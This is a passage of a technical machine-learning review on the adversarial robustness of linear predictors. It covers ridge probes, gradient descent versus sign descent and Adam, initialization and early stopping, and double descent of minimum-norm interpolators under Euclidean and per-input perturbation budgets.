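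The Llama figures weakly suggest the same thing. If the noise variance of 0.14 calculated above is about right, half of the ridge probe's held-out error of 0.28 comes from coefficients that the penalty has shrunk too far for prediction. Directions that ridge suppresses would then contain real information about birth year. However, the interventions suggest that the network does not use this information in the 100 directions with the largest least-squares weights.

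Emneby and colleagues' theory establishes that least squares is prone to put weight on useless low-variance directions but, as they acknowledge, not that the useful directions have high variance or that ridge regression finds them. Their case for ridge rests on experiments with one language model and one toy network. These experiments use continuous targets, whereas most probes in practice sort inputs into classes.

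Too much regularization also does harm. In both testbeds, the intervention loss falls to a minimum as $\lambda$ grows and then rises again. In Llama, the ridge direction first turns toward the intervention-trained direction and later away from it. When $\lambda$ is very large, the variances in the denominator of the coefficient formula become negligible, and the weights become proportional to the covariances $c_i$. This is generally neither the best predictor's direction nor the direction of greatest variance. The Llama test uses only the direction of the weights, not their length, so the rise in intervention loss there comes entirely from the change in direction. The worst-case risk also depends on the length, which keeps shrinking toward zero as $\lambda$ grows, along with the predictor's usefulness.

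Researchers who use probe weights for editing disagree about whether to accept this rotation. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which steers the chemical properties of generated molecules, uses unpenalized regression on the grounds that ridge may shrink or rotate the fitted direction. In the experiments of Emneby and colleagues, ridge helped because it rotated the direction. *RAPTOR* (2026) penalizes its classification probes but chooses the penalty strength by validation accuracy. For the hidden Markov network, that criterion would select the least-squares probe over the ridge probe that steers the output, so Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ by the intervention loss instead.

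## Gradient descent from random starting weights

Ridge regression with a positive penalty has only one solution, so every algorithm that finds it returns the same weights. If the penalty is zero and the data do not vary along some direction, many weight vectors fit equally well, and the result depends on the algorithm's starting weights and how it updates them. Starting weights also matter when the data vary only slightly along a direction and training ends before the coefficient there has converged. Practitioners train neural networks by gradient descent from random weights, usually without knowing how much of the random start remains after training, but we can calculate this for a linear predictor.

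### The error after t steps

Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient of the loss from the weights, where $\eta$ is the step size. Let the loss be half the mean squared error, which saves a factor of 2, and suppose that data are unlimited and noiseless. The gradient is then $\Sigma(w - w^*)$, and one step gives

$$w(t+1) - w^* = (I - \eta\Sigma)\,\big(w(t) - w^*\big).$$

Along the principal direction $v_i$, multiplying by $\Sigma$ is the same as multiplying by the variance $s_i$. After $t$ steps the error in that coefficient is therefore

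$$w_i(t) - w_i^* = (1 - \eta s_i)^t\,\big(w_i(0) - w_i^*\big).$$

If $s_i = 0$, the factor is 1 and the coefficient never moves. If $s_i$ is small, it moves slowly. With $s_i = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.5$, each step removes 0.005 percent of the error, so 95 percent remains after 1,000 steps and half remains after about 14,000. Along a direction with variance 1, the same step size halves the error at every step. A much larger $\eta$ would not solve the problem, because the error along $v_1$ grows without limit once $\eta$ exceeds $2/s_1$.

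An error of 1 in the coefficient along the direction with variance 0.0001 adds only 0.0001 to the standard risk, so someone who stops training when the loss levels off will usually stop long before that coefficient reaches its final value.

### What the starting weights cost

Ma and colleagues applied this calculation to their linear model, whose principal directions are frequencies, some of them empty (without energy, so with zero variance). As the introduction showed, every weight vector that is correct on the other frequencies is a perfect predictor with a worst-case risk of $\varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert^2$. (Their general formula for the worst-case risk lacks a square root in its middle term, which should contain the root of the standard risk, as in the version by Scetbon and Dohmatob. The slip does no harm here, because that term is zero for a perfect predictor.)

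Gradient descent finds one of these perfect predictors. It learns the true coefficients on the frequencies with energy and leaves the starting weights on the others, so the worst-case risk after training is

$$\varepsilon^2\Big(\sum_{s_i>0} (w_i^*)^2 + \sum_{s_i=0} w_i(0)^2\Big).$$

If the starting weights are independent, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, the expected value of the second sum is $\tau^2$ times the number of empty frequencies. When almost all frequencies are empty, the starting weights therefore add about $\varepsilon^2 d\tau^2$ to the worst-case risk.

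The relationship between $\tau^2$ and $d$ determines whether this effect grows with the number of inputs. The table is for ten frequencies with energy and an attack budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Inputs $d$ | Added worst-case risk, $\tau^2 = 0.01$ | Added worst-case risk, $\tau^2 = 1/d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.010 |

For true weights of length 1, the worst-case risk is 0.01 if nothing of the starting weights remains after training. With a fixed $\tau^2$, the risk added by the starting weights is proportional to the dimension $d$, and at $d$ = 1,000,000 it is 10,000 times as large as that 0.01. With $\tau^2 = 1/d$, the starting vector has a length of about 1 in any dimension, and the added risk levels off as $d$ grows. Common initialization schemes for neural networks scale the variance in roughly this way.

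The scaling $\tau^2 = 1/d$ does not remove the effect of dimension for every kind of attack. If the adversary may change each raw input by up to $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change in the prediction depends on the sum of the absolute weights instead of their Euclidean length. For a random start with this scaling, that sum is about $0.8\sqrt d$, or 8 for 100 inputs and 800 for a million. The adversary's budget also grows with the dimension, because a change of $\varepsilon$ in every input has Euclidean length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

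Ordinary testing can detect leftover weights along directions that only the training sample misses, unlike those on empty frequencies. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, analysed gradient descent on a finite sample of Gaussian inputs with equal variance in all directions. When the number of examples $n$ is smaller than the number of inputs $d$, the sample misses a share $1 - n/d$ of the directions. They call these directions a frozen subspace because the weights in it keep their starting values however long training lasts. Those weights raise the standard risk too. If the random starting weights are as large on average as the true ones, the frozen subspace contributes twice as much error as it would with a start at zero.

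### Sign-based updates

Gradient descent at least leaves the unused weights alone, but some popular alternatives change them. Adam and RMSProp, two widely used training algorithms, divide the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable speed. Without the running averages, this rule becomes sign descent, in which every weight moves by exactly $\eta$, up or down:

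$$w(t+1) = w(t) - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\Sigma(w(t) - w^*)\big).$$

Ma and colleagues analyse sign descent as a simplified model of the two algorithms.

Sign descent can give the weights a component along an unused direction even when it starts from zero. Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature without error, one in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit, and the target is the Celsius temperature. As deviations from their means, the readings are $x$ and $1.8x$, so the data vary only along the direction $(1, 1.8)$. The gradient always points along this line, so gradient descent from zero stays on it and reaches the weights $(0.24, 0.42)$, the shortest pair that predicts perfectly. Sign descent uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, which are equal here, so it moves both weights by the same amount and ends near $(0.36, 0.36)$. These weights also predict perfectly,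 but they have a component of 0.14 along the unused direction and a worst-case risk about 8 percent higher.

Ma and colleagues work out a case with three inputs. Their principal directions are $v_1 = (1,1,1)/\sqrt3$, $v_2 = (1,0,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $v_3 = (1,-2,1)/\sqrt6$, and the variance along $v_3$ is zero. Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the current errors in the first two coefficients. The gradient for the three raw weights is

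$$(A + B,\; A,\; A - B), \qquad A = \frac{s_1 e_1}{\sqrt3}, \quad B = \frac{s_2 e_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

As long as $|A|$ is larger than $|B|$, all three entries have the same sign, and the step points along $v_1$. Once $|B|$ is larger, the first and third entries have opposite signs. Each step then reduces the error along $v_1$ by $0.58\eta$ and the error along $v_2$ by $1.41\eta$, but it also moves the unused coefficient by $0.82\eta$. That movement keeps the same direction until $e_1$ reaches zero. After that, the sign of $A$ alternates, and the unused coefficient oscillates around the value it has reached. Its gradient component is always zero, so nothing reverses the shift.

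In the experiment the variances were 0.01, 0.0025 and 0, the target coefficients 5, 10 and 0, and the starting coefficients 0.01, −0.01 and 0.02. At first $|A|$ was 0.029 and $|B|$ was 0.018, so only the first coefficient moved. By the formulas above, $|A|$ and $|B|$ became equal when $e_1$ had shrunk from 4.99 to about 3.07. The unused coefficient then drifted by 1.41 times the remaining $e_1$, to about −4.3. The squared length of the weights should therefore be about 144, compared with 125 for gradient descent, a ratio of 1.15. The measured ratio of worst-case risks was 1.146.

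The paper predicts a range from 1.04 to 1.15. Its lower end would require $|A|$ and $|B|$ to be exactly equal at every step, which practically never happens, so the upper end is the real prediction. The main text also has a misprint in the formula behind this range. When $|A|$ starts out larger than $|B|$, the predicted ratio is

$$1 + C\,\frac{(w_2^*)^2}{(w_1^*)^2 + (w_2^*)^2}, \qquad \frac34\Big(\frac{s_2}{s_1}\Big)^2 \le C \le 3\Big(\frac{s_2}{s_1}\Big)^2,$$

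as the paper's appendix has it. The main text puts the first target weight in the numerator, which would give a range of only 1.01 to 1.04 and leave the measured value outside it.

Ma and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is always more robust than sign descent in this setting. That holds only if the starting weights are negligible, as their approximation assumes. Sign descent can also push a large starting weight toward zero, and it would then end with the lower risk. The effect is also modest. They assume that $s_2$ is less than a third of $s_1$, which limits the ratio in their formulas to less than about 1.29. The drift also depends on the choice of raw inputs. If the three raw inputs were the frequencies themselves, the gradient for the empty frequency would be exactly zero, and sign descent would not change its weight.

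But sign descent is much faster than gradient descent. At the experiment's step size of 0.01, gradient descent needs about 28,000 steps to halve the error along the direction with variance 0.0025, while sign descent removes nearly all of it in under 1,000. Adam's errors followed nearly the same path as sign descent's, including the growth along the unused direction. This supports using sign descent as a simpler model of Adam, at least for this problem.

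### Zero initialization, weight decay and early stopping

The simplest remedy is to start gradient descent at zero. The unused coefficients then stay at zero, and full training gives the minimum-norm interpolator whenever an exact fit exists. However, zero initialization does not address label noise, which by itself inflated the coefficients along low-variance directions in the previous section.

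On a finite, noisy sample, gradient descent heads for the least-squares coefficient, whose error along a sample principal direction is the accidental covariance $u_i$ divided by the sample variance $\hat s_i$. After $t$ steps the error is

$$w_i(t) - w_i^* = (1-\eta\hat s_i)^t\big(w_i(0) - w_i^*\big) + \big[1 - (1-\eta\hat s_i)^t\big]\frac{u_i}{\hat s_i}.$$

Advani and Saxe derive the continuous-time version. During training, the first term shrinks and the second grows at the same rate, so noise gradually replaces the starting error in a low-variance coefficient. Early stopping, or ending training before the fit converges, limits the noise but leaves more of the starting error.

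Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which makes the procedure gradient descent on the ridge objective. The factor $(1-\eta\hat s_i)^t$ becomes $(1-\eta(\hat s_i+\lambda))^t$, and the coefficient converges to its ridge value. Along a direction of zero variance, the starting weight now decays as $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$.

The next table uses the earlier example, with 100 training examples, noise variance 1 and a direction of variance 0.0001 along which the true coefficient is zero. The example now also includes a direction of zero variance. The random starting weights have a coefficient of 1 along both directions, and the step size is 0.5.

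| | Start left, variance 0.0001 | Typical noise, variance 0.0001 | Start left, variance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, 1,000 steps | 0.95 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Random start, 100,000 steps | 0.01 | 9.9 | 1 |
| Zero start, 1,000 steps | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Zero start, 100,000 steps | 0 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Random start, weight decay $\lambda = 0.01$, 1,000 steps | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

When gradient descent starts from zero, stopping after 1,000 steps keeps the noise at a twentieth of its final size. With a random start, stopping then limits the noise equally but leaves nearly all of the starting coefficient in place. Weight decay reduces both the noise and the starting coefficient, but it introduces the bias of ridge regression, as Ma and colleagues point out. It also takes many steps to work. With $\lambda = 0.00001$, more than 99 percent of the starting weight along the zero-variance direction would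 remain after 1,000 steps.

Early stopping from zero closely resembles ridge regression. Along a direction of variance $\hat s_i$, gradient descent reaches a share $1 - (1-\eta\hat s_i)^t$ of the least-squares coefficient after $t$ steps, and ridge regression keeps a share $\hat s_i/(\hat s_i+\lambda)$. If $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$, the two shares are almost equal where the variance is well below $\lambda$, and both are close to 1 where it is well above. For example, after 1,000 steps at $\eta = 0.5$ the matching penalty is 0.002, and a direction of variance 0.0001 keeps 4.9 percent of its coefficient under early stopping and 4.8 percent under ridge. In the simulations of Advani and Saxe, the best stopping time gave a standard error within 3 percent of the best ridge penalty. They add that this requires small starting weights. From a random start, early stopping resembles a penalty on the distance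 from the starting weights, so it does not help if those weights cause the adversarial sensitivity.

Scetbon and Dohmatob extend the comparison to worst-case risk, for Gaussian inputs, unlimited data and gradient descent started at zero. For any Euclidean attack budget, some stopping time gives a worst-case risk at most 1.69 times the lowest that any linear predictor can reach. If all variances are equal, some stopping time reaches that lowest risk exactly. Running to convergence can give a much higher risk, even without noise, when the target depends on low-variance directions. Gradient descent learns the coefficients along those directions last, so stopping early leaves out the coefficients that raise the risk under attack the most relative to their value for prediction.

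The guarantee is specific to Euclidean attacks. In a counterexample by Scetbon and Dohmatob, two inputs have variance 1 and the true weights are $(1/\sqrt m, 1)$ for a large number $m$. The adversary can move the first input much further than the second, because the size of a perturbation is measured by $\sqrt{\delta_1^2/m + m\,\delta_2^2}$. The best response is to drop the first weight, which adds only $1/m$ to the standard risk and makes the predictor almost immune. But because the variances are equal, gradient descent from zero keeps the two weights in their true proportion, so it can't shrink the first without also shrinking the useful second one. As $m$ grows, gradient descent becomes arbitrarily worse than the optimum, even with the best stopping time. Rescaling the inputs to suit the attack before training restores the guarantee, but this requires knowing the attack in advance.

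Neural networks cannot start with all weights at zero, because the hidden layers would then have zero gradients and never learn, but they can start from smaller random weights. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* reports that this makes two-layer ReLU networks less sensitive to perturbations orthogonal to the data, as does a sufficiently strong penalty on the squared weights. The algorithm in *Minnorm training* (2018) instead shrinks weights only in directions the data do not constrain, and in a linear test problem it reached the same test error from starting weights of any size.

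### Gradient descent and adaptive methods in neural networks

Ma and colleagues studied the linear model because of a difference they had seen in image classifiers. They trained networks without weight decay on seven datasets, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, and with Adam and RMSProp. They chose learning rates by validation accuracy and averaged the results over three training runs. The right half of the table gives the average accuracy under random noise, a Euclidean attack and an attack that changes each pixel by a limited amount. All figures are percentages.

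| Dataset | Clean: SGD | Clean: Adam | Clean: RMSProp | Perturbed: SGD | Perturbed: Adam | Perturbed: RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 99 | 99 | 78 | 66 | 64 |
| FashionMNIST | 91 | 91 | 91 | 78 | 68 | 71 |
| CIFAR10 | 90 | 91 | 90 | 63 | 58 | 56 |
| CIFAR100 (top 5) | 85 | 85 | 85 | 56 | 45 | 48 |
| SVHN | 96 | 96 | 96 | 69 | 66 | 65 |
| Caltech101 (top 5) | 86 | 88 | 88 | 71 | 55 | 53 |
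| Imagenette | 89 | 90 | 90 | 68 | 59 | 58 |

"Top 5" counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. SGD led by 3 to 18 points on every dataset when the inputs were perturbed, although its accuracy on clean inputs was the same or slightly lower. Its lead was less consistent in the detailed results, where RMSProp did slightly better under the weakest Euclidean attack on CIFAR100. With batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, RMSProp nearly matched SGD on Caltech101, but the adaptive methods mostly stayed behind elsewhere. SGD also did better on a dataset of spoken commands. Adding momentum to SGD changed little.

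As a counterpart to the length of the linear model's weight vector, Ma and colleagues used an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in output per unit change in input. SGD had the smallest bound on all seven datasets, as the theory would suggest. But the difference in bounds between two optimizers was a poor guide to the difference in their perturbed accuracy. On CIFAR100, the bounds for SGD and Adam differed by only 4 percent (40.4 and 41.9), but perturbed accuracy differed by 10 points. On Caltech101, the bound for RMSProp was 75 percent higher than for Adam, but their perturbed accuracies were within 2 points of each other. Such bounds can be very loose, so this is weak evidence either way. The experiments also do not separate leftover starting weights from weight that the adaptive updates added.

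Later work mostly agrees that SGD is more robust, but under different conditions. The closest match is *Training Neural Networks with Optimal Double-Bayesian Learning* (2026), which compares SGD with Adam on noisy test data from four tasks, including digit recognition and malaria cell detection. SGD made fewer errors at every noise level, and the gap nearly always widened as the noise increased. However, the noise was random, whereas an adversary would choose perturbations to cause errors.

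Two other works use adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs. *Generalist++* (2025) combines several separately trained learners. Switching an adversarially trained learner from SGD to Adam noticeably reduced robustness, while switching the learner trained on clean data to Adam gave the best clean accuracy with comparable robustness.

In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared SGD with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, on CIFAR10. A standard network trained against per-pixel attacks kept 46 percent accuracy under such attacks with SGD and 40 percent with AdamW. Under attacks limited by the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which were not used in training, it kept 8 percent with SGD and 10 percent with AdamW. When they trained against this second kind of attack instead, accuracy under per-pixel attacks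 was 17 percent with SGD and 22 percent with AdamW. Clean accuracy was about 13 points higher with SGD under both kinds of training. AdamW therefore seems to have fitted the task less well overall, whereas Ma and colleagues compared networks that were about equally accurate on clean images.

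## Minimum-norm fits as the number of inputs grows

When training starts from zero, gradient descent converges to the minimum-norm interpolator whenever an exact fit exists. The starting weights contribute nothing to this fit, but label noise does, and its effect depends strongly on the dimension ratio γ = d/n. In the simplest case, the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, so Σ is the identity matrix. The population then has no low-variance directions, although a finite training sample still does.

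### Low variance by accident

In a sample of 100 examples with 90 uncorrelated inputs, some combinations of the inputs happen to change very little from one example to the next. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, says how little. When n and d are both large, the nonzero eigenvalues of $X^\top X/n$ lie almost entirely between

$$(\sqrt\gamma - 1)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (\sqrt\gamma + 1)^2 .$$

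For γ = 0.9, the sample variances run from about 0.0026 to 3.8, although the population variance is 1 in every direction. With label noise of variance 1, the coefficient along a direction with sample variance $\hat s$ has a typical error of $1/\sqrt{n\hat s}$. With 100 examples, this error is 0.1 where the sample variance is 1, and 1.9 along the direction with the lowest sample variance.

The problem is about as bad with 110 inputs, but it disappears with 1,000. Every nonzero sample variance is then above 4.6, so the typical error is below 0.05. In 1,000 dimensions, the 100 training vectors are nearly orthogonal, and each has a squared length of about d. The sample variance along the directions they span is therefore around d/n = 10, and the minimum-norm fit shrinks the noise because it divides by this variance.

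This kind of inflation shows up in ordinary test error, because the excess standard risk is $\lVert\hat w - w^*\rVert^2$ when Σ is the identity.

### The length of the fitted weights

Let r be the length of the true weight vector. As n and d grow with their ratio fixed at γ, the squared length of the minimum-norm fit, averaged over the label noise, approaches

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat w\rVert^2 \to \begin{cases} r^2 + \sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma < 1,\\[2mm] \dfrac{r^2}{\gamma} + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \gamma > 1,\end{cases}$$

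and the standard risk approaches

$$\mathbb{E}R(\hat w) \to \begin{cases} \sigma^2 + \sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma < 1,\\[2mm] \sigma^2 + r^2\Big(1-\dfrac1\gamma\Big) + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \gamma > 1.\end{cases}$$

Hastie and colleagues proved both limits for any independent inputs, Gaussian or not, that have mean zero, variance 1 and a finite moment of order slightly above four.

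For Gaussian inputs, the terms follow from results in the earlier sections. When γ < 1, the fit is ordinary least squares, and each of its d coefficients has noise variance $\sigma^2/(n-d-1)$. These variances sum to $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$, which tends to $\sigma^2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. When γ > 1, the fit without noise is the projection of $w^*$ onto the span of the training inputs. This projection keeps on average a share n/d of the squared length, which gives the term $r^2/\gamma$. The noise term follows from swapping n and d in the earlier sum, because $X^\top X$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $XX^\top$, where examples and inputs have swapped roles. The result is $\sigma^2 n/(d-n-1)$, which tends to $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$.

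Extra inputs shorten the weights for another reason, which holds for any data. Suppose d is already larger than n, and add one more input to the same training set. The old interpolator, with a weight of zero on the new input, still fits every target, so the new minimum-norm fit can be no longer than the old one. It is usually shorter because it can spread the fit over more weights.

Ribeiro and Schön give a finite-sample bound, assuming that the input distribution looks the same from every direction and has thin tails. With high probability, the length of the fit is at most a multiple of $r/\sqrt\gamma$ plus a noise term that also falls as $1/\sqrt\gamma$. One constant has no stated value, so the bound establishes the rate of decline but not the actual length.

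### Double descent under Euclidean attack

The table gives the limits for $r^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$. The last column is the worst-case risk for Gaussian inputs at a Euclidean budget of ε = 1, computed from the closed form in the introduction.

| γ | Smallest nonzero sample variance | Squared weight length | Standard risk | Worst-case risk, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 2 | 2 | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 10 | 10 | 36 |
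| 1.1 | 0.0024 | 10.9 | 11.1 | 39.6 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.21 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Both risks grow without limit as γ approaches 1 from either side, and fall again beyond it. Statisticians call this pattern double descent because the risk first falls and then rises as the model grows, as in the classical picture, but then falls a second time. The worst-case risk peaks at γ = 1 because both of its parts, the standard risk and the weight length, diverge there.

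Beyond the peak the two parts can move in opposite directions. If r is larger than σ, the standard risk has a local minimum at

$$\gamma = \frac{r}{r-\sigma}$$

and then climbs toward $r^2+\sigma^2$, the risk of a predictor that always answers zero. (Ribeiro and Schön print the minimum as r/(r + σ), which is less than 1 and so cannot lie in this region.) The weight length, however, keeps falling. For $r^2 = 2$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ the minimum is at γ = 3.4. Between there and γ = 10 the standard risk rises from 2.83 to 2.91, while the worst-case risk at ε = 2 falls from 12.2 to 7.2. Ribeiro and Schön simulated this case with 300 training examples, and the results stayed close to their theoretical bounds.

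In this example, a fit with more inputs than examples can have a lower worst-case risk than any fit with fewer inputs than examples. The true weights have a worst-case risk of 13.5, and least squares with γ < 1 cannot do better than that, but the zero predictor has a worst-case risk of only 3. At ε = 2 the attack is so strong that the best linear predictor ignores the inputs, and a very wide minimum-norm fit does well because its predictions are close to zero.

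Adding more inputs also never makes the wide fit better than the zero predictor in worst-case risk. For large γ, any gain in accuracy over the zero predictor is proportional to 1/γ, but the cross term in the worst-case risk, which multiplies the weight length by the average residual, shrinks only as $1/\sqrt\gamma$. For any fixed ε above zero, the worst-case risk therefore approaches that of the zero predictor from above.

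At smaller budgets, interpolation can have a lower worst-case risk than the zero predictor but a higher one than least squares with γ below 1. With $r^2 = 5$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and ε = 0.1, the lowest worst-case risk beyond γ = 1 is about 5.2, compared with 6 for the zero predictor and 2.6 for least squares at γ = 0.5.

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derived the best possible tradeoff between standard and worst-case risk for uncorrelated Gaussian inputs. Every optimal predictor is a scaled-down copy of the true weights. The minimum-norm fit averages to such a copy, $w^*/\gamma$, but individual fits scatter around it because the training inputs span a random subspace and the targets are noisy. At γ = 2 with $r^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$, the exact copy $w^*/2$ has squared length 0.25 and a worst-case risk of 2.4 at ε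 = 1, while the fit has squared length 1.5 and a worst-case risk of 7.1. The shrinkage therefore helps, but most of the fit's squared length comes from its scatter around $w^*/2$.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) shows that adversarial training also returns the minimum-norm interpolator, provided the attack budget used in training does not exceed a threshold. In the paper's experiments, this threshold increased with d/n.

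Ribeiro and Schön illustrate double descent with the records of 442 diabetes patients. They expand ten measurements per patient into a varying number of random nonlinear features and fit the model to 300 of the patients. The length of the weight vector determines how far an adversary can move the prediction by editing these features. An adversary who can change only the ten original measurements cannot produce most feature vectors, so the formula does not directly apply to that attack.

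### Changing every input at once

The second descent depends on measuring the attack by its Euclidean length. If the adversary may instead change every input by up to ε, the prediction can move by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, $\lVert\hat w\rVert_1$. For d weights of similar size, this sum is roughly $\sqrt d$ times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. As inputs are added, each weight shrinks, but the adversary can exploit more of them.

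The next table is for 100 training examples and $r^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$, with the true weights spread over all inputs.

| Inputs d | Euclidean length of the fit | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 3.3 | 27.6 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 11.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 11.3 |

As the number of inputs grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the Euclidean length falls by two thirds, while the sum hardly changes. In both cases, an adversary who can change each input by a tenth of its standard deviation can shift the prediction by more than 1.

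Ribeiro and Schön found this levelling-off in simulations, also with 100 examples. Their explanation relies on the conjecture that when a vector $w^*$ in d dimensions is projected onto a random n-dimensional subspace, the absolute values of the projection's entries add up on average to $c\sqrt n\,\lVert w^*\rVert$. They estimated c at about 0.8 from simulations, and proved that the sum is rarely far from its average.

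The conjecture cannot hold exactly for every $w^*$ and every d. When d is barely larger than n, the projection hardly changes $w^*$, and the absolute values of the entries of a vector of length r can sum to anything between r and $r\sqrt d$. But the conclusion Ribeiro and Schön draw from the conjecture is correct, and a short symmetry argument proves it for Gaussian inputs.

Rotating all the training inputs about the axis $w^*$ leaves the targets unchanged, because they depend on the inputs only through $x^\top w^*$. The fitted weights rotate with the inputs. Gaussian inputs are as likely after the rotation as before, so the part of $\hat w$ perpendicular to $w^*$ is equally likely to point in any direction perpendicular to $w^*$.

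The entries of a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions behave like independent normal variables with variance $1/d$, so their absolute values add up to about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt d \approx 0.80\sqrt d$. This accounts for the constant in the simulations. The part of $\hat w$ along $w^*$ cannot reduce the average sum, because the perpendicular part is equally likely to have either sign and $|a+b| + |a-b| \ge 2|b|$.

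What remains is the length of the perpendicular part. The fit has a component of about r/γ along $w^*$, so the squared length of the rest is $r^2/\gamma - r^2/\gamma^2 + \sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$. Multiplying by d = γn gives, for large samples,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat w\rVert_1 \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\sqrt{n\Big[r^2\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big) + \sigma^2\,\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\Big]} .$$

As inputs are added to a training set of fixed size, this lower bound tends to $0.80\sqrt{n(r^2+\sigma^2)}$, which is 11.3 in the example. The sum is at most $\sqrt d$ times the Euclidean length, and this upper bound tends to $\sqrt{n(r^2+\sigma^2)}$, or 14.1. The sum therefore levels off between these two values, whatever the direction of the true weights.

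A later theorem covers the sum of absolute weights without needing this symmetry. Han and Xu (2023), in *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators*, work out the distribution of the whole fitted vector when the labels are noisy and d/n stays within fixed limits. For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, their result implies that the fitted weights behave like

$$\hat w_j \approx \frac{w_j^*}{\gamma} + \text{independent normal noise of variance } \frac1d\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} + \frac{r^2(\gamma-1)}{\gamma^2}\right].$$

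This is what ridge regression with a penalty of γ − 1 would produce from direct, noisy measurements of each true weight. The interpolator has no explicit penalty, but the surplus of inputs acts like one. The approximation is accurate for any quantity that changes by no more than the weights do, such as the sum of absolute weights divided by $\sqrt d$. It holds for every $w^*$ of bounded length when the inputs are Gaussian, and for most $w^*$ with a wider class of inputs.

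At the opposite extreme, the adversary's changes to the inputs may sum to at most ε in absolute value. The best attack then changes only the input with the largest weight. With 1,000 inputs in the example above, that weight is about 0.05, so an attack with ε = 1 shifts the prediction by about 0.05. With the same ε, the shift is 0.46 under a Euclidean limit and 11.6 if the limit applies to each input separately.

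### Budgets that grow with the dimension

A fixed attack budget ε becomes smaller relative to a typical input vector as the number of inputs d grows. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the typical input vector has length $\sqrt d$, so a perturbation of length 1 is a tenth of the vector's length when d = 100 and a hundredth when d = 10,000. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression: Phase-Transitions and Precise Tradeoffs for General Norms*, call an attack genuinely small if its budget is much smaller than the average size of an input vector, measured in the attack's own norm. That average is about $\sqrt d$ for Euclidean attacks. For attacks that limit the change to each input separately, it is the average largest absolute entry of the vector, which grows only as $\sqrt{\log d}$.

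Ribeiro and Schön treat the same issue by rescaling the inputs. Dividing every input by η multiplies the minimum-norm weights by η and leaves the predictions unchanged, so an attack of size ε on the scaled inputs has the same effect as one of size ηε on the original inputs. Choosing $\eta = \sqrt d$ keeps the average Euclidean length of the inputs constant as d grows, and $\eta = \sqrt{\log d}$ does the same for their largest entry.

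The table shows how far the adversary can shift the prediction of a minimum-norm fit as d grows and n stays fixed.

| Budget on inputs of variance 1 | Euclidean attack | Attack on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | falls as $1/\sqrt d$ | levels off |
| Proportional to $\sqrt{\log d}$ | falls as $\sqrt{\log d/d}$ | grows as $\sqrt{\log d}$ |
| Proportional to $\sqrt d$ | levels off | grows as $\sqrt d$ |

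The worst-case risk grows as the square of the shift, so in the bottom right cell it is proportional to the number of inputs. Ribeiro and Schön found this pattern when they simulated attacks on every input, using 100 examples and a budget of 0.1 on the scaled inputs. But this combination allows very large perturbations. A Euclidean budget of $0.05\sqrt d$ is 5 percent of the length of a typical input vector. If the adversary can change each input by $0.05\sqrt d$, then with 10,000 inputs it can move every one by five standard deviations.

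With a Euclidean budget proportional to $\sqrt d$, the shift levels off at a value proportional to $\sqrt{n(r^2+\sigma^2)}$, which increases with the number of training examples $n$. Ribeiro and Schön conclude that more data can make an interpolating fit less robust. Part of the increase is harmless in the sense that the fit recovers more of the true weights, and when $d$ is much larger than $n$, the true weights would be more sensitive than the fit. The rest of the increase comes from fitting noise. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) prove a related result for interpolators of smooth nonlinear functions, where extra data can do harm by putting more noisy training points within the adversary's reach.

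### Many weak features

The idea that high dimension makes accurate predictors fragile comes in large part from an example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The task is to predict a label y that is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95 percent of the time. Each of the other d features is normal with mean ηy and variance 1, where $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$. With 10,000 such features, η is 0.03, so each one alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but their average has the right sign more than 99 percent of the time.

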